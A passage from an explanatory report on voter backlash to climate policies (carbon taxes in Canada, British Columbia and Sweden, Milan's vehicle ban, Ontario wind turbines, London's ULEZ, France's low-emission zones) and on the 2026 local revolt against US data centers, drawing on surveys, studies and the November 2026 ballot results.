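Canada tried roughly what the French respondents had rejected. From 2019 the federal government charged for carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and returned about 90% of the money to households. The price rose from C$20 a tonne to C$80 in 2024. In 2024–25 a family of four in Alberta received C$1,800 a year. People outside metropolitan areas got an extra 10% at first and 20% from 2024, because they tend to drive farther and have fewer alternatives. Canada's parliamentary budget office calculated that most households got back more than they paid in direct charges, though its estimates were less favorable when it included effects on jobs and investment.

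Many Canadians didn't know they were getting a carbon tax rebate, and those who did often underestimated it. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same people five times before, during and after the tax's introduction. Party loyalty shaped their views more than what they stood to gain. When the researchers told people the true amount of their rebate, support didn't rise and may even have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. In Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance, telling people the amount raised support only modestly.

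The design of Canada's carbon tax made the cost much easier to trace than the benefit. Drivers paid the charge whenever they filled up, while the rebate at first came as a credit on the annual income tax return. The government switched to quarterly payments in 2022 and gave the rebate a clearer name in 2024, but by then the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was campaigning to "axe the tax." People were also struggling with high inflation.

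The larger rural rebate didn't end regional complaints. In October 2023 the federal government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. Homes on the prairies mostly use natural gas, which wasn't exempt, and Saskatchewan's government responded by refusing to collect the charge on gas for heating.

In March 2025 Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Canada and set the consumer carbon charge to zero from April 1. Big industrial emitters still had to pay a carbon price. Canada had seen no uprising on the French scale, but the party that created the charge abolished it weeks before winning an election. The rebate had probably left most households better off than the charge alone would have, but it hadn't won the policy enough support.

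### Taxes that lasted longer

British Columbia's carbon tax had a better start. The province introduced it in July 2008 at C$10 a tonne, which added less than three cents to a liter of gasoline, and raised it to C$30 by 2012. Just before the tax began, the government sent every resident C$100. It returned the rest of the revenue through lower taxes and credits, and later added a payment for northern and rural homeowners. In the 2009 election, the opposition New Democratic Party promised to scrap the tax and lost. Murray and Rivers (2015) report in *British Columbia's Revenue-Neutral Carbon Tax* that most people opposed the tax at first but the public generally supported it three years later.

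Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that cut income taxes, and its rate is now one of the highest in the world. Between 2000 and 2004 it raised the rate from 370 to 910 kronor a tonne. That increase of roughly €60 was larger than France's before 2018. But Sweden also lowered an older energy tax on gasoline, so the total tax on a liter rose only slightly. Many Swedish homes had already switched from oil to district heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant. In France, the carbon tax rose alongside the diesel tax and the price of oil, and many people had no substitute for their car or boiler.

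Swedes also tend to trust their government more than the French do. In their 2020 paper, Douenne and Fabre cite research in which countries with more political trust had more ambitious climate policies. This is only a correlation, and people may trust their government partly because earlier reforms treated them fairly. Greater trust may help explain why Swedes accepted a promise to cut other taxes in return, while most of the French respondents dismissed the promise of a dividend.

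Even these taxes were not secure. In 2019 hundreds of thousands of Swedes joined a Facebook group called Bensinupproret, "the gasoline uprising," and Sweden cut its fuel taxes in 2022 when prices jumped, although it kept the carbon tax. In British Columbia, the New Democrats ended the consumer carbon tax on April 1, 2025, the same day the federal charge ended. The party had earlier lost an election promising to scrap the tax, then raised it in office.

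## How did voters answer vehicle bans and wind turbines?

A carbon tax affects almost everyone who buys fuel, so it is hard to tell who turned against a government because of it. A ban on older cars or a new wind farm hurts some people but not others who are otherwise much like them. Researchers have compared how the two groups vote in Milan and in Ontario, Canada.

### Milan's ban on older cars

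Milan has some of the most polluted air of any European city. In July 2018 its mayor, Giuseppe Sala of the center-left Democratic Party, announced a low-emission zone called Area B. The zone covers 72% of the city's land, where 97% of its residents live. It bans the most polluting vehicles from 7:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. on weekdays. Their owners can't pay to enter, as they could under a congestion charge, but each had 50 days of access in the first year.

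The ban depends on a car's fuel and its "Euro" class, the European Union emission standard it met when new. The classes run from Euro 0 for the oldest cars to Euro 6 for the newest. In February 2019 Milan banned Euro 0 gasoline cars and diesel cars up to Euro 3, and that October it added Euro 4 diesel cars. In total the ban covered about 118,000 of the city's 684,000 registered vehicles.

Lega, a right-wing populist party known mainly for opposing immigration, led the resistance to the zone and collected signatures to abolish it. The region's governor, Attilio Fontana of Lega, complained that "Milan is becoming a city for the rich only." The party said it also wanted cleaner air and proposed free exhaust filters and more public transport instead.

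Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, used the emission classes to estimate how the ban changed votes. A diesel Euro 4 car and a gasoline Euro 4 car may have been built in the same year, but only the diesel lost access to the city. In January 2021 YouGov surveyed 1,073 car owners living in the zone. The main analysis compares 293 people who owned a diesel Euro 4 car when Sala announced the ban with 412 owners of gasoline Euro 4, gasoline Euro 5 and diesel Euro 5 cars, which the ban did not cover.

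Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of the median Milan resident's gross annual income. Fewer than one in ten reported no loss. The owners estimated these losses themselves, and some may have exaggerated out of annoyance.

The researchers then looked at the European Parliament election of May 2019, ten months after Sala's announcement and four months before the ban on diesel Euro 4 cars took effect. Owners of these cars were therefore voting in anticipation of the ban. The study found that the ban made them 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a very large effect given that the party's support in the sample was 24.4%.

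The Democratic Party didn't measurably lose votes among owners of banned vehicles, even though its mayor was responsible for the ban. Only 3% of survey respondents who switched to Lega had voted for the Democratic Party in 2018, while 49% had voted for very small parties. Few respondents had voted for those small parties, so the exact proportions are unreliable. Still, a backlash may strengthen a rule's loudest opponent without weakening the party that made the rule.

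### How large was the shift to Lega?

The 13.5 points are the average of six estimates that range from 9.4 to 18.3, and their size depends on whom the researchers compared with whom. People who buy diesels tend to drive more than people who buy gasoline cars, and owners of older cars may differ politically from owners of newer ones. To remove both differences, Colantone and colleagues used a method called difference in differences:

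Effect of the ban = (diesel − gasoline among Euro 4 owners) − (diesel − gasoline among Euro 5 owners)

Each term is the share of a group that voted for Lega. No Euro 5 owner was subject to the ban, so the gap between diesel and gasoline drivers in that class should reveal how the two kinds of driver differ anyway. The paper's estimates imply the following support for Lega, in percentage points above or below that of gasoline Euro 5 owners:

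| Car | Banned? | Raw difference | Adjusted for age, gender, education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline Euro 5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Gasoline Euro 4 | No | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Diesel Euro 5 | No | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Diesel Euro 4 | Yes | −2.2 | +3.0 |

In the adjusted figures, diesel drivers were 7.8 points more likely than gasoline drivers to vote for Lega among Euro 4 owners, and 10.5 points less likely among Euro 5 owners. The difference, 18.3 points, is the highest of the six estimates. More than half of it comes from Euro 5 owners, whom the ban didn't affect. The estimate is too high if diesel Euro 5 owners disliked Lega for some reason that didn't apply to diesel Euro 4 owners, or if the survey happened to include too many diesel Euro 5 owners who disliked Lega.

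*What the Eighteen-Point Green Backlash Measures* (comradeS, 2026), an AI-written replication, raised this problem. It compared owners of banned cars with all unaffected owners and found a gap of only 2 points, or 8 after adjusting for personal characteristics, both consistent with the table above. The adjustment widens the gap because the owners of banned cars were richer and better educated, and such people are usually less likely to vote for Lega. About 39% of the owners of banned cars earned more than €70,000 a year, compared with 6% of gasoline Euro 4 owners. They weren't the poor drivers Lega said it was defending, although the study left out owners of the oldest cars, who probably had less money.

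The simple comparison isn't necessarily better, because it mixes the effect of the ban with other differences between diesel and gasoline drivers. The two methods give similar results once the researchers also account for how each person voted in an earlier election. The difference-in-differences estimates are then 9.4 to 14.6 points, and the paper's coefficients imply roughly 10 to 13 for the simple comparison. A weakness of both methods is that people reported their past votes from memory, up to four and a half years later.

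Human researchers have also checked the study. Caro, Labovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The Political Consequences of Green Policies"*, reproduced its main results and broadly agreed with its conclusions, but found smaller effects and suspected that the original ones were overstated. Their notebook, *Robustness checking and exploration*, gives the plainest picture of what happened. Between the 2018 and 2019 elections, support for Lega rose from 13% to 24% among the banned owners. It rose from 12% to 18% among gasoline Euro 4 owners, from 19% to 22% among gasoline Euro 5 owners and from 14% to 15% among diesel Euro 5 owners. (These percentages seem to count people who didn't give an answer as not voting for Lega, which makes them all a little low.)

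Lega was gaining everywhere in Italy, but it gained 5 to 10 points more among owners of banned cars than in the other three groups. Colantone and colleagues found no sign that diesel Euro 4 owners were already moving toward Lega before the announcement. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had applied to diesel Euro 5 cars instead. The ban probably won Lega votes among the people it hurt, and an effect of 5 to 15 points fits the evidence better than any single figure.

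### What the banned owners wanted

Owners of banned cars didn't turn against environmental protection. They were as likely as other drivers to take short showers, buy recycled products and support a climate-neutral Italy by 2050. They were more likely than others to express interest in buying a tree from a company that plants them and in donating to a Milan parents' group that campaigns against smog. But expressing interest didn't require paying anything, and only one person in the whole survey bought a tree through the link provided.

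But owners of banned cars were 36 points more likely to agree that protecting the environment is more the responsibility of governments and big companies than of citizens. Colantone and colleagues conclude that these voters objected to bearing the cost of a policy that benefited the whole city. Even so, they voted for a party whose members of the European Parliament had opposed ratifying the Paris climate agreement. Objections to how a rule's costs are divided can therefore strengthen politicians who oppose the rule's purpose.

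The city compensated some owners, and those who received money toward a replacement vehicle or public transport were no more likely to vote for Lega than unaffected owners were. Colantone and colleagues warn that the money may not explain this. Owners had to apply for it, so recipients may already have differed from other owners, and the survey didn't record when they received it.

The timing is a strong reason for doubt, because applications opened only seven weeks before the election, and only to people on low incomes. The city opened the scheme to everyone in 2020, so payments from that round could have influenced the 2019 vote only if people expected them before the city had announced anything.

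The losses from Area B didn't depend on where people lived. Everyone in the survey lived inside the zone, where a banned driver's neighbor might get cleaner air without losing the use of a car. Milan is therefore evidence that a large loss concentrated on a few people can change votes even without regional neglect or rural resentment. The survey can't show how drivers from outlying towns reacted, although the ban keeps their older cars out too. The study also doesn't estimate the ban's total effect on the election, which may include votes the Democratic Party gained from people who liked the cleaner air.

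### Wind turbines in Ontario

In Ontario, the burden of a green policy did depend on where people lived. The province's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act in 2009 to replace coal power and create jobs. The act offered developers long contracts to sell wind and other renewable energy at a guaranteed price. It also took away municipalities' power to block the projects, much as West Virginia's HB 2014 later did for data centers. Dalton McGuinty, the premier, thought developers would otherwise go from town to town without finding one that would accept them. "The local politics are just so difficult to manage," he said in an interview.

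In a 2010 poll, 90% of people in Ontario supported wind power in their own region. But more than 50 groups formed to oppose it, and 78 municipalities passed resolutions against turbines, though these had no legal force. Both main opposition parties promised to end the guaranteed prices.

Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how many votes the Liberals lost over wind turbines in Ontario. Companies often build unpopular facilities where residents are too poor or disorganized to resist, which makes it hard to compare places with and without them. In Ontario, towns had no say, and developers chose sites with strong wind and willing landowners, so a precinct's politics had little to do with whether it got turbines.

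Stokes compared 6,186 precincts in 26 mostly rural districts across the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. By 2011 developers had proposed turbines in 184 of the precincts and were operating them in 52. The Liberals' share of the vote fell by about 4 points more in precincts with a proposal than in similar precincts without one and by about 10 points more in precincts with working turbines. Losses extended to precincts 3 kilometers away. Stokes got similar results when comparing only rural precincts and when using wind speed to predict where turbines would go. The estimate for working turbines is less certain because it relies on few precincts.

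People had not gotten used to the finished turbines by the next election. In *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished*, a summary of the research, Stokes adds that turnout didn't rise much near the turbines, so most of the loss probably came from regular voters changing sides. The same voters hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy. They knew which government was responsible, as the theory of traceability predicts.

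The Liberals lost their majority in 2011 by one seat, and newspapers blamed the turbines. Stokes estimates that the turbines cost the party about 6,050 votes, an average of some 230 in each of the 26 districts. That would change the result only in very close races, so the newspapers may have been wrong about the majority. The government still responded by stopping almost all new wind projects, so a small, concentrated minority changed a policy that most of the province supported.

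Opponents got a full repeal of Ontario's Green Energy Act seven years later, after Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won the 2018 election, in which electricity prices were also a major issue. The new government canceled 758 renewable energy contracts and the White Pines wind project, according to law firm Torys' briefing *A New Era for Renewable Energy in Ontario* (2018). The province also gave municipalities back their authority over where projects go, according to the Government of Ontario's *Repeal of the Green Energy Act* (2018).

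The Ford government later changed course on wind power. Open Council's *Ford government cancels PEC wind farm, pays $231M in penalties*, a local news article, reports that the cancellations cost about C$231 million and that in 2023, facing a possible doubling of electricity demand, the government began planning to buy more wind power. The policy's opponents had won a change in who decides that outlasted the halt to construction.

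Ontario's Liberals lost votes where they had put turbines, while Milan's Democratic Party seems to have kept its votes as Lega gained. One reason may be that the turbines' opponents were neighbors who could organize locally, while the drivers affected by Milan's ban were scattered across a city of more than a million people and needed a party to connect them.

Individual losses can still add up to a regional divide. *Far right against green* (2025) uses the European Social Survey to argue that people who stand to lose from environmental protection are driving a split between green voters in metropolitan areas and far-right voters elsewhere. This survey evidence is weaker than Stokes's comparison of the same precincts over time, because people in big cities differ from people elsewhere in many other ways.

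### London's by-election

London charges drivers £12.50 a day to use older, more polluting vehicles in its Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ). In 2023 the Labour mayor, Sadiq Khan, planned to extend the zone from inner London to all of Greater London on August 29. Most cars already met the standard, but OnLondon's *Uxbridge* notes that only 58% of vans did in 2022, so the charge was a particular problem for people who needed a van for work.

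Almost six weeks before the extension, the outer London constituency of Uxbridge and South Ruislip held a by-election to replace Boris Johnson, the former prime minister. Labour was well ahead in national polls and hoped to win. City AM's *Uxbridge by-election* reports that the Conservative candidate, Steve Tuckwell, campaigned against ULEZ and kept the seat for his party by 495 votes, then called the result a "referendum on ULEZ". ITV News' *Uxbridge by-election* (2023) reports that Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, agreed that the zone had cost his party the seat and said the mayor needed to "reflect".

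UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Uxbridge and South Ruislip* shows that Labour's share of the vote rose by 5.9 points and the Conservatives' fell by 7.5. An independent who had put "Anti-ULEZ" in his name got 208 votes. If ULEZ affected the result, then, it did so by limiting Labour's gains. That could easily have decided the seat, since Labour would have won if 248 Conservative voters had switched to it. But nobody surveyed drivers as Colantone and colleagues did in Milan, and both parties had reasons to blame the mayor. PoliticsHome's *Labour MP Says ULEZ Is A "Useful Scapegoat"* reports that one Labour MP thought the zone was a convenient excuse.

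The by-election affected other policies more than it affected ULEZ, because politicians treated one narrow result as a warning about climate policy in general. The Institute for Government's *Will the Uxbridge by-election prove a crossroads for net zero?* (2023) observed within days that both main parties seemed less keen on green policies. That September the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new gasoline and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035.

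Khan kept his plan, and the extension took effect on schedule. Opposing it could help the Conservatives in one outer suburb, but it didn't win them the mayoralty. In May 2024 Khan won a third term against the Conservative Susan Hall, who had promised to reverse the extension. Two months later Labour won Uxbridge and South Ruislip in the general election, with the same candidate who had lost the by-election.

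### France's low-emission zones

France came much closer to abolishing its zones. The government created low-emission zones (ZFEs) in 2019 and expanded them in a 2021 climate law. Drivers display a sticker that rates their vehicle from 0 for electric to 5 for the dirtiest diesels, and cities gradually ban the worst ratings. The law requires a zone in every urban area of more than 150,000 people from 2025, but only 25 areas have one, often with exemptions and weak enforcement, according to The Connexion's *Constitutional Council blocks removal of low-emission zones for drivers in France*. Opponents argued that the bans hurt poorer households most because they can't afford newer cars. Some local authorities complained that the state had given them too little money to run the zones.

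In 2025 members of parliament from the far-right National Rally and the conservative Republicans added the abolition of ZFEs to a government bill meant to cut paperwork for businesses. The French government tried to rewrite the clause with *Amendement n° 8 (Rect)* (2026), but the National Assembly rejected the amendment on April 14, 2026. Both chambers passed the bill, including the abolition, on April 14 and 15.

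Socialists, Greens and some centrists, including the former prime minister Élisabeth Borne, took the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect. On May 21 the council struck down the abolition of ZFEs because it had no real connection with the original bill. The council didn't consider whether the zones were a good idea. The bill had grown from 28 articles to 84 in parliament, according to Corte costituzionale's *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Italian constitutional court's research service.

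*France's ZFEs* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that the country's low-emission zones were still operating in late August. The campaign against them continues, and Marine Le Pen, the National Rally's longtime leader, has announced a new bill. Strasbourg plans to take 43,000 cars off its roads next year, while Lyon is slowing its own plans, according to *Cette grande métropole française va interdire les Crit'Air 3 puis 2* (2026), an article on the motoring site Caradisiac.

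The zones seem to work. *Les ZFE renforcent le verdissement du parc automobile*, a study by Insee, the national statistics office, found that nine zones in large regional cities led people to switch to cleaner cars sooner and helped reduce emissions. The study appeared in August 2026, four months after parliament voted to abolish the zones. The procedural ruling kept them in place but did not resolve the complaint about who pays, so parliament could vote on them again.

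### The four rules compared

In these four cases, a rule's survival depended more on whether its opponents controlled the office that could repeal it than on how many people it angered. Opponents won that office in Ontario but not in Milan or London. In France they had the votes in parliament but put the repeal in the wrong bill.

| Rule | Who paid | Did the cost follow geography? | Who mobilized | Did the rule survive? |
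|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan's Area B | Owners of older cars, mostly diesels | No, banned owners lived beside unaffected ones | Lega | Yes, it was still in force in 2023 |
| Ontario's Green Energy Act | People living near turbines | Yes, up to about 3 kilometers away | Local anti-wind groups, municipalities and both main opposition parties | No, the government halted new wind projects after 2011 and its successor repealed the act in 2018 |
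| London's ULEZ extension | Drivers of older vehicles, especially vans | Partly, since the extension affected outer London | Conservatives | Yes, it took effect in August 2023 |
| France's ZFEs | Owners of older cars, mostly diesels | Partly, since the zones are in cities but also affect people who drive in | National Rally, the Republicans and a drivers' association | Yes, but only because the Constitutional Council struck down the repeal in May 2026 |

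## What is the revolt against data centers aimed at?

Unlike drivers in Milan and villagers in Ontario, who wanted governments to withdraw a rule, opponents of data centers mostly want governments to adopt one. It is usually a moratorium, a temporary halt on new applications while officials write permanent limits. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counts 603 local restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026 in 445 counties, about one in seven. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026.

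The opposition has also grown. An April 2026 count found 268 opposition groups on Facebook with more than 360,000 members, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). By August the count had reached 580 groups with more than 640,000 members, Tilton reports. These totals may count some people more than once, since one person can join several groups. Two of the three organizations behind the count, Evitable and Together Against AI, campaign about AI in general, so they have some interest in reporting a large number.

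Estimates of how many projects the opposition has stopped depend on what they count. Brookings cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. According to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), Heatmap News counted only cancellations that followed opposition from local officials and found 20 in the same months, twice the previous quarterly record. It's hard to say what share of all projects this is. Yglesias (2026), in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, couldn't find a reliable count of the data centers built in 2025.

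### When local governments act

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, matched the restrictions to 2,191 data center projects and followed about 2,800 counties month by month to see when each adopted its first restriction. In an average month, about one county in 1,000 did so. In the month a project became public and the five months after it, the rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or about 18 more counties per 1,000. It then fell sharply. Miklian compared counties within the same calendar month, so the general rush of 2026 doesn't explain the pattern.

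More than half of the counties with restrictions (256 of 445) had no data center project on record. In Boise, Idaho, for example, the mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" three days after the November 2026 midterms, and the council approved it within the week, although the city had no applications for one (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Counties with a project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction (about 27%, compared with 10% of counties without a project), but counties without projects account for most restrictions because there are far more of them.

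Opposition groups may help restrictions spread. Miklian found that in the three months after a county adopted its first restriction, distant counties where the same group was active adopted restrictions at a rate of about one in 14 per month, compared with one in 900 across all counties. After he accounted for other differences, the estimated effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. Groups may also choose to work in counties that are already receptive to restrictions.

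### Do the restrictions stop construction?

Early restrictions may have had no effect on whether companies start building data centers. Miklian compared projects announced in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the share started was 7.9 percentage points lower in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points lower to 2 points higher. Without these adjustments, companies had started 16% of projects in counties with early restrictions and 47% of other projects, but they had announced most of the projects in the first group in 2026 and had had less than a year to start them.

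Miklian found that companies had started construction on 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, and on one of 39 in counties without it. He had expected the opposite, with the fewest starts where residents had organized first.

One possible reason is that restrictions often exempt the project that prompted them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers in March 2026 but let two projects already seeking permits continue. Independence, Missouri, made a similar exception. By the time residents can protest a permit application, a new rule may come too late to cover the project.

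It's also unclear how often the restrictions caused the cancellations. Of the 24 canceled projects in counties with early restrictions, developers canceled ten before the restriction and six in the same month. Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's ban doesn't cover land outside the city. The study is good evidence that local governments react quickly to projects, but much weaker evidence that their reactions stop the projects.

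### The November votes

On November 3, 2026, voters supported limits on data centers in almost every local vote on the issue. Miklian counts 42 questions in 39 places, and the side that wanted limits won all of them, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. Thirty-two of the votes were binding.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counts 40 of 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The difference is among the questions that proposed limits:

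| Question | Miklian | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Would have limited data centers or opposed them | 29, all approved | 28, of which voters approved 27 |
| Would have allowed data centers or supported them | 13, all rejected | 13, all rejected |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

Ballotpedia's one exception is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, 325 to 105, a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large projects. Miklian counts only questions specifically about data centers, which may be why he leaves Harwood out. The two lists must differ in other ways too, because Ballotpedia's covers ten states and Miklian's covers eight.

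Harwood is an ambiguous exception. The proposal that voters rejected there would not have affected Applied Digital's multibillion-dollar data center, which already had approval. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, denied that the result was a simple verdict on data centers, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that residents who supported the proposal blamed its defeat on a campaign against it.

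Most of the places that voted already had organized opposition, because a question usually gets on a ballot when residents collect signatures or a council expects a fight. The results therefore don't represent American towns as a whole. Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 questions. A group named Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages there, and all ten passed, according to Ruddock.

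National opinion may be similar, though. In a survey of more than 3,200 adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65% opposed a data center in their area and fewer than 20% supported one. Among people with an opinion, more than three-quarters were opposed, close to the median result in November.

The opposition crosses party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% of voters supported limits. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did. Most of these places may be Republican because such questions get on the ballot mainly in small towns, which tend to vote Republican.

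### Is the revolt rural?

The figures don't show a mainly rural revolt. The table compares the rural share of restrictions and opposition groups with the rural share of people, counties and data centers. It uses the county definition of rural throughout. The data center figures come from The Daily Yonder's June 2026 analysis.

| What is counted | Share in rural counties |
|---|---|
| US residents | About 14% |
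| US counties | About 62% |
| Operating data centers | About 6% |
| Data centers recently approved or under construction | 12% |
| Opposition groups on Facebook, June 2026 | 27% |
| Local restrictions, August 2026 | 25% |

Rural areas' share of the restrictions is smaller than their share of counties but larger than their share of the population or of data centers. None of these comparisons is clearly the right one. The count treats all local governments equally, so a ban in a village of 500 counts as much as one in Boise, and rural areas have many small governments. Some of the restrictions counted were only proposals.

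The county definition also counts some revolts as metropolitan even though they look rural to the people in them. Granville, a village of a few thousand people, counts as metropolitan because its county belongs to the Columbus metropolitan area. Fortune (2026) describes angry crowds at board meetings in both "farming towns and growing suburbs".

City voters have also backed bans by large majorities. The Los Angeles suburb of Monterey Park voted 86% to 14% for its ban, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). City governments can be more divided. Greenwood reports that the Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium in 2026 before passing a 135-day one by 7–5.

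Tilton suggests that bans are less common in rural areas partly because cities have hosted data centers for longer, and partly because rural residents face extra obstacles to organizing, including a lack of local news. Miklian's data support the point about local news. By the month a project first appeared in his records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. By then, residents had taken some action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and nine of the 96 without it, though journalists may also have gone where people were already protesting.

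However, local news coverage made almost no difference to whether a county adopted a restriction. Among counties Miklian could follow for another five months, 11 of 82 with coverage adopted one, as did 10 of 82 without it. A lack of news may keep residents from finding out in time to protest, but these numbers don't show that it makes restrictions less likely.

### What people ask for and whom they blame

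The best record of what opponents want comes from local government meetings. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 meeting transcripts from 48 states and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. The share of meetings discussing them rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% in spring 2026. The researchers divided the discussions into about 10,000 passages and had an AI model classify each by topic, speaker and tone.

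Land use, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in about 25 to 40% of the meetings, jobs and taxes in 20 to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10 to 15%. When only officials spoke, the share of positive passages was nearly 25 percentage points higher than the share of negative ones. When the public did most of the talking, the negative share was about 60 points higher. The AI model that labeled the passages made mistakes, but it rarely confused support with opposition. Of 50 passages that the researchers marked as negative, it labeled only three positive.

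People who speak at meetings aren't typical residents. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend have disproportionate influence over local land-use decisions. The gap between officials and residents who stay home may therefore be smaller, although polls suggest that most of those residents oppose data centers too.

Online discussions focus more on how officials and companies make decisions. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, along with more than 100,000 comments. An AI model classified about 31% of the posts as opposed and 12% as supportive. Among the opposed posts, 43% were mainly about water and power, and 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals. Another 13% were calls for political action, such as a national pause, and 8% were about who benefits and who pays.

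The share about water and power is probably too high, because the researchers told the model to label as opposed any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health. The posts also end in January 2026, before local governments adopted most of the restrictions.

Residents often blame officials for negotiating before the public knows about a project. Miklian reports that residents of Waterloo, Iowa, demanded a pause when they learned that officials had offered a developer tax breaks and a one-dollar land price, and the council then adopted one. Developers commonly require construction teams to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, so some residents find out only when building starts. Pollster Buchanan told the site that voters aren't simply for or against data centers but are "concerned about being listened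 to." Cramer heard a similar complaint in rural Wisconsin about distant decision makers, but in data center disputes the decision makers often live in the same town.

Residents' demands reflect this distrust of officials. TechSpot reports that residents want clear information about backup generators, emissions and noise controls. In November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a veto over very large developments, and voters in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from data center developers who want certain tax breaks. Some developers have sued over bans and moratoriums, arguing that local officials exceeded their authority.

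### Is it really about AI?

It's much harder to tell how many opponents are angry at AI itself. Rauh and colleagues' list of topics doesn't include AI or jobs that AI might replace, so their study doesn't measure how often people raised either.

In a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, support for a large facility depended most on whether people thought it would make their area a better or worse place to live, according to Harvard's Salata Institute. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, said people judged data centers as they would any big industrial project. The blog post *The American people really hate data centers* argues instead that the opposition is mostly not about physical effects, since data centers are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more damage to their neighbors' health.

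The comparison with coal plants is good evidence that something other than pollution matters, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. Secret negotiations, higher electricity bills or distrust of technology companies could have the same effect. The two arguments also rely on polls from different times, and opinion was changing fast. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that opposition to nearby data centers in Georgia rose by five points in a few months.

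National campaigners explicitly connect their opposition to data centers with AI. *Demands for data center moratoriums surge* (Gurley, 2025) reports that more than 230 organizations signed a letter in 2025 asking Congress for a national moratorium on data centers. The letter described generative AI and cryptocurrency as generational threats. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that criticizes the bill, quotes Ocasio-Cortez on "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

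The bill's sponsors are asking for more AI governance, and they would use anger about data centers to get it. Voters who reject a data center may not support every AI law Congress passes, and a village's zoning vote can't show whether they would.

### What the doubters said, and what the midterms showed

In late December 2025, some Democrats were urging their party to loudly oppose AI. Eric Levitz disagreed in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). Polling at the time partly supported his doubts. Aton (2025), in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*, reported that most people were barely paying attention and that opinion could still move either way.

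Opinion then turned strongly against data centers, and politicians followed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, which found that comments on data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest facilities, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Trump continued to defend data centers but conceded that they needed "a little public relations help", according to ABC News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026).

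Several candidates who wanted limits on data centers won in November. Ruddock lists Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott after calling on him to impose a moratorium, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, who both want a pause. Democrats also took control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills was a major issue. A network of political groups backed by AI investors spent millions of dollars with little success.

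These results don't prove that data centers decided the elections. Democrats gained more than 260 state legislative seats nationwide, and Ruddock acknowledges that voters had many other concerns. In Michigan's Senate race, voters didn't have a clear choice on the issue. The Republican, Mike Rogers, had backed a one-year moratorium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, who won, wanted no more approvals until there were "federal-level guardrails", as OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports.

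The local votes are better evidence against the doubters because people voted on data centers directly. But those votes were about land, buildings and tax terms, so they don't show whether anger at AI in general can win elections.

### Places that want a data center

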